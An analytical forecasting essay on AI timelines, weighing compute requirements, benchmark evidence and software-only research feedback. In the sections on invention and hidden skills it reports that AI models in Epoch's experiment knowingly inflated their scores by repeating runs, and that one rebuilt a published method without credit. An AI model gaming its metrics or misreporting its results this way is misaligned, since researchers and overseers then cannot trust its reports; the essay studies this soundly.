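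Part of the early failure had nothing to do with training compute. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually deleted its older moves. When testers let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output. A forecaster who had attributed that gap to a missing skill that required three orders of magnitude more training compute would have been badly wrong.

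This is strong evidence that learning the rules of a small unfamiliar world isn't many orders of magnitude away. But it falls short of the Steam test, because a commercial game can last dozens of hours and often requires quick reactions to moving images, so it also tests the multimodal understanding on Besiroglu's list. Developers may also have trained their models on games similar to ARC's.

In the November 2026 debate, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027. A forecaster who expects this should make part of the update now. Suppose they would put 50% on R being below 10³⁰ FLOP if AI passes the test, and 20% if it fails. If they are 80% sure that AI will pass, their probability today should already be 44%. So the results on games lower the upper end of the range, and Erdil's prediction lowers it further for anyone who shares it.

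### Long tasks at a computer

Patel also raised with his guests the finding in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Erdil distrusted the tasks, such as repairing a scrambled part of a model, because they were compact and had a clear measure of success. Real research involves vague instructions and huge bodies of code. He expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but no job consists only of booking flights, and he thought combining such steps was the hard part.

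In 2023 he had expected that AI around 2033 would help engineers a great deal, but that it might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug slow and complicated code, and have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, is useful here because it covers work that OpenAI's researchers actually handed to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main estimates:

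| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on longer tasks than they had on shorter ones in March. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

Success still falls quickly as tasks get longer. In October, the log-odds of success were 0.46 lower on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which took roughly half as long. If that rate held, agents would finish about 13% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. The decline is steeper than in METR's tests and much steeper than in the office assignments that Mertens and colleagues used, as one would expect if more can go wrong in real projects.

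The type of work also matters. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. That is close to the weakness Erdil had predicted. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cites an earlier OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration*. In that report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over six months had needed at least one human intervention, and agents spent little of their time on high-level planning. OpenAI said that its systems could do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged ideas.

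Epoch AI, which is not a frontier laboratory, found similar evidence when it tested AI on its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate parts of his job, and AI failed every task. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were scoring 65% on average on an expanded set of tasks, which required them to find the context themselves and use ordinary tools. The two sets of tasks differ, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

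Long-horizon work is therefore now a weak skill rather than a missing one, years earlier than Erdil's 2023 picture implied. This should shift probability towards lower values of R, but less than the results on games do. Performance falls steeply as tasks get longer, so it is still unclear how much more training a month-long project would need.

### Inventing something new

In 2025, Besiroglu thought that models could solve problems someone had isolated from their context, but were poor at choosing a direction that would lead to something bigger. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting, although the models had more mathematical knowledge than any person. Patel replied that reasoning models had existed for only six months and that developers hadn't yet trained them to look for connections between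 ideas.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. But Moravec's paradox predicts that AI will succeed at mathematics early, so defenders of the wide range can accept these results without changing their minds about the other missing skills.

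To test invention in AI research, Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text prediction (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that method too recently for either model to have learned about it.

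Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it slowed training considerably. After correcting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules, Epoch put the figure at 15%, and Sol seemed to have reached it by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, although their notes show they knew this would inflate the result.

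Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Evidently, carrying out the idea was difficult, as well as having it.

Other tests partly support this argument. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a research task without internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method. MINT Research describes a Princeton project, CRUX, in which agents wrote papers on researchers' unpublished questions, and those researchers graded the papers and rejected them. But *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, in which Fable improved on the best existing solution, while Opus 4.8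 and GPT 5.5 fell back on an older one and mostly adjusted its settings. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, researchers at OpenAI credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The defenders have been closer to right about this skill than about any other they named. But the failures are weaker evidence for a high R than they seem. Models that lack a skill needed for human-level work haven't reached human level, and the non-arrival update already accounts for that. To distinguish an R of 10²⁸ from one of 10³⁶, we would need to know the size of the gap and how fast it is closing. A score of 15% on one task reveals little about either, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. These results mostly leave the range as wide as it was.

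### The skills that nobody listed

Checking a list of language models' known shortcomings can't reveal the ones missing from it. During a discussion that Tsvi and Abram had before their written debate, an audience member named Mateusz compared their exchange to whack-a-mole, because Tsvi kept naming shortcomings and Abram kept suggesting fixes. Mateusz argued that Abram should at some point conclude that there were more shortcomings that no one had yet put into words.

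The random process can include skills that are not yet known to be missing. Suppose a forecaster who has seen the 2026 results gives a 40% probability to one missing skill, 40% to two and 20% to three, and still assumes that AI acquires them at a rate of one per three orders of magnitude of compute. If each acquisition has a 50% chance of revealing another necessary skill, the effect is the same as halving the rate.

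| Assumption | R below 10³⁰ FLOP | R above 10³⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Three skills missing, as in 2025 | 8% | 35% |
| One to three missing, none hidden | 37% | 15% |
| One to three missing, others possibly hidden | 20% | 43% |
| Flat prior after the failure at 10²⁷ | 21% | 29% |

Progress on the named skills should greatly raise the chance of a low R. Hidden skills can undo more than half of that increase, and they make very high requirements more likely than they are under the flat prior.

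The inflated reports in Epoch's experiment show a gap that neither Besiroglu nor Erdil listed in the interview. An employer can't hand a project to a researcher who misreports the results, however capable that researcher is. This gives Mateusz's warning some support. Abram answered that researchers can fail to fix such gaps as often as they like, because a failed attempt to improve a model loses them only time. He added that AI might take over the work of fixing the gaps before it was finished.

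Neither of them discussed what matters most for R, which is how much training compute it takes to close each hidden gap. The table adds three orders of magnitude for every gap. Some gaps need far less, since Sol's score on ARC's games rose when testers just stopped deleting its notes. Misreporting may be similar, because it probably depends more on what developers reward than on how long they train. If most hidden gaps are like these, the forecaster should stay close to the 37% and 15% in the second row. If most are more like invention, where even models that had seen the answer fell short, the third row is more accurate.

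## What the remaining width means for dates

To turn a range of compute requirements into a range of dates, a forecaster has to assume how fast effective compute will grow. We can start with round numbers. From the end of 2026, let effective compute grow by one order of magnitude a year through 2030, and by 0.3 a year after that, as money and chips run short. The flat prior has 14 orders left above 10²⁷ FLOP, so

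chance by the end of 2030 = 4 / 14 ≈ 29%

chance by the end of 2045 = (4 + 15 × 0.3) / 14 ≈ 61%

Half the range is seven orders of magnitude. Developers cover four of them by the end of 2030 and need ten more years for the other three, so the median date is the end of 2040.

Because of the slowdown, compute takes four years to grow through the first four orders of magnitude of the range and 33 years to grow through the last ten. A forecaster who reached the start of 2030 without seeing human-level AI would put the chance of it arriving that year at 9%. If it had still not arrived by the start of 2031, the forecaster would give only a 3% chance for that year, and the median would have moved from 2040 to 2047.

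### How much scaling is left

In *AI Timelines*, Cotra and Kokotajlo both expected growth in training compute to slow. For a few years developers could buy more of the available chips, but after that chip production would have to speed up. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the slowdown, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive after, which widened her range of dates considerably.

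In his 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu estimated the slack at three or four orders of magnitude. Counting from Grok 3, that puts the limit between about 5 × 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of up to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, for a network of American sites in 2030, falls inside that range. Developers have used about a third of an order of magnitude since the interview. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the rest would last until between late 2030 and early 2032. If it grows threefold a year, as it has for OpenAI's largest runs, the rest would last until between 2032 and 2034. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expected growth in training compute to slow.

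Once spending stops rising, cheaper chips alone would add about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. The contribution from algorithms is harder to guess. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, as Erdil's doubts about algorithmic progress suggest, it adds another 0.12, and the total is close to the round figure of 0.3. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the total is 0.65.

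| Growth to the end of 2030 (orders a year) | Growth afterwards | By end of 2030 | By end of 2045 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (round numbers) | 0.3 | 29% | 61% | 2040 | 2059 |
| 0.95 (compute threefold, algorithms threefold) | 0.3 | 27% | 59% | 2041 | 2060 |
| 1.18 (compute fivefold, algorithms threefold) | 0.3 | 34% | 66% | 2038 | 2057 |
| 1.18 (compute fivefold, algorithms threefold) | 0.65 | 34% | 100% | 2034 | 2043 |

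The second row is a little pessimistic, because slower growth would leave some slack after 2030. Even so, the choice between the measured growth rates hardly changes the forecast, and algorithmic progress after the slowdown matters much more. In the last row, developers cover the whole range by early 2045, but only because algorithms improve threefold every year for 18 years, cutting the compute needed by a factor of several hundred million. That row is best read as an optimistic limit, because much of the algorithmic progress measured up to 2023 depended on growing scale.

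### Narrower and higher distributions

The next table keeps the growth rates of the third row and changes the distribution. The weak and strong evidence are the two cases from the earlier updating example. The last row gives the distribution for someone who defends the wide range and thinks that three skills are missing, with independent thresholds.

| Distribution of R | By end of 2030 | By end of 2045 | Median | 90th percentile |
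|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over 14 orders | 34% | 66% | 2038 | 2057 |
| Weak evidence from current models | 44% | 75% | 2033 | 2055 |
| Strong evidence from current models | 59% | 88% | 2029 | 2048 |
| Three missing skills, separate thresholds | 4% | 28% | 2052 | 2060 |

A forecaster's reading of today's models therefore matters far more than the exact growth rate. It moves the chance of human-level AI by 2030 from 4% to 59%, and the median date by more than two decades. It affects later dates less. Someone who finds the evidence strong should still allow a 12% chance that 2045 passes without human-level AI, because compute will be growing slowly by the time it reaches the remaining high requirements.

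### The forecasters' own dates

Forecasters' published medians also span decades, though they refer to different milestones. The 2023 figures come from *AI Timelines*, and the April 2026 figures come from Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Erdil gave his later dates in two conversations with Patel.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs | 4 years (2027) |
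| Cotra | 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs | 13 years (2036) |
| Erdil | 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years (2063) |
| Erdil | April 2025 | All remote work | about 2045 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The date for this milestone isn't directly comparable with Erdil's, since a company could pass it long before AI could do every remote job. Erdil's own dates are easier to compare with each other, and they have moved more than twenty years earlier since 2023. If he meant his 2026 forecast to include physical work, his date for remote work has moved even further.

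Kokotajlo's April date was more than a year earlier than his previous one, partly because he lowered his requirement for an automated coder after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought such a coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut the task length to one year.

Erdil's date of 2040 matches the median from the flat prior with round growth rates only by coincidence, since his 2025 article, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used revenue trends and inference compute. He assumed that AI could do all remote work once Nvidia's yearly revenue reached the $20 trillion that such work earns worldwide. If revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, that would take seven or eight years. If it kept growing by the same number of dollars each quarter, it would take centuries. He chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by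 about 30% at each doubling, and settled on 20 years. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

His second argument compared the computing power of all AI systems with that of all human brains, and gave a similar date. Neither argument uses a distribution over training compute, so the 2045 date doesn't depend on a log-uniform prior. Even if R were below 10³⁰ FLOP, his argument about the shortage of chips to run the AI would still apply. Evidence about revenue does bear directly on his forecast. Kokotajlo reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold a year as it passed $10 billion, which is some evidence against an early slowdown, though it comes from one young company. Besiroglu told Patel that he would change his mind considerably if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion,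 but not if it reached $100 billion.

### Progress without more chips

All of these calculations assume that algorithms improve at a steady rate or slow down. When Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, met Kokotajlo again in November 2026, Patel found that they agreed on a good deal. Their main remaining disagreement was over software-only feedback. Erdil described a loop that continues for many orders of magnitude before it dies out, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. He put the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20%, and thought Kokotajlo's figure was over 50%.

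Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are close to fully automating their research and are slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and weaknesses such as needing huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly.

Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether the returns to software research are above or below one. With returns of r, software efficiency doubles r times each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

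| Returns, r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for three orders, if the first doubling takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 10 months |

This simple model leaves out two obstacles that Eth and Davidson discuss: researchers may need ever more computing power to discover better algorithms, and each new model takes time to train.

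Erdil made the first of these objections in 2025, adding that research also needs data from the real world. He expected a researcher's job to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general, which would leave little time for feedback to bring the date forward. He admitted that his arguments were not very strong, and he thought software-only feedback was about as likely as not if they failed. Overall, he gave a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. In 2026 he gave a similar or higher probability to feedback within three years.

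Data may be less of an obstacle than he supposed. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study by Patel and Jerry Han that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in text prediction than better designs did. The main improvements in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields and AI could probably do too. But Cindy Wu, the critic Patel was answering, argued that the hard part is choosing a measure of progress that AI can't game. Epoch's invention test supports her, because both models in it knowingly inflated their scores.

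Erdil's other worry was that important algorithms help only at large scale, so researchers with fixed chips would stop finding them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for feedback, but probably not by much. He thinks companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so growth in scale should account for little of the measured progress.

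### Evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The best evidence on feedback so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured this with Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index.

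Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

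Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Larger training runs also add to effective compute, so if algorithms supply all of the acceleration, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3. Better algorithms require compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which brings her estimate to around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold.

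Cotra thinks this could compound very quickly, but she also calculates that doubling the pace would take a lot of extra labour if the supply of chips didn't grow to match. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that METR's finding counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

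The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI researchers would become good enough before 2029 for a company to prefer them to the best human team working without AI. By November all the group's forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

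Google DeepMind's evidence suggests the opposite. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

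The two statements may be compatible. The News International explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. That help could be essential and still only make up for ideas getting harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The remark fits the October report less well because the article also attributes a faster launch schedule to AI. Still, an executive's comment in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment. Anthropic may also be ahead of Google DeepMind here, which would help explain why METR's estimate fell when it included other companies. This evidence doesn't yet justify doubling the growth rate for the whole industry.

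### How far feedback would move the dates

At threefold annual gains, ten years of algorithmic progress adds up to 4.8 orders of magnitude. If a burst of feedback added that much before the end of 2030, effective compute would grow by 9.5 orders of magnitude by then instead of 4.7. The next table shows the chance of human-level AI by that date for different probabilities of such a burst, using the growth rates from the comparison of distributions.

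| Distribution of R | No burst | 20% chance | 50% chance | Certain burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over 14 orders | 34% | 40% | 51% | 68% |
| Strong evidence from current models | 59% | 65% | 74% | 88% |
| Three missing skills, separate thresholds | 4% | 9% | 17% | 31% |

Raising the chance from 20% to 50%, roughly from Erdil's view to Kokotajlo's, adds 8 to 10 percentage points, while switching between the distributions can add more than 50. The two questions are probably more closely connected than the table shows, because AI that can automate research is more likely to arrive soon if R is low.

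Progress could add nearly five orders of magnitude without being explosive. Algorithms improving at five times today's pace for two and a half years would be enough, and Davidson's moderate view of compute bottlenecks might allow that pace. A doubling of the overall pace of progress, like the one METR estimates at Anthropic, would also be enough if it spread to the companies training the largest models and lasted from 2027 to the end of 2030. Someone who doubts an explosion will happen could therefore still reasonably use the 50% column.

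The shape of the prior would stop mattering by the end of 2030 only if feedback added 9.3 orders of magnitude to the 4.7 that developers already expect, enough to cover all 14. Those 9.3 orders equal nearly twenty years of algorithmic progress at today's rate.
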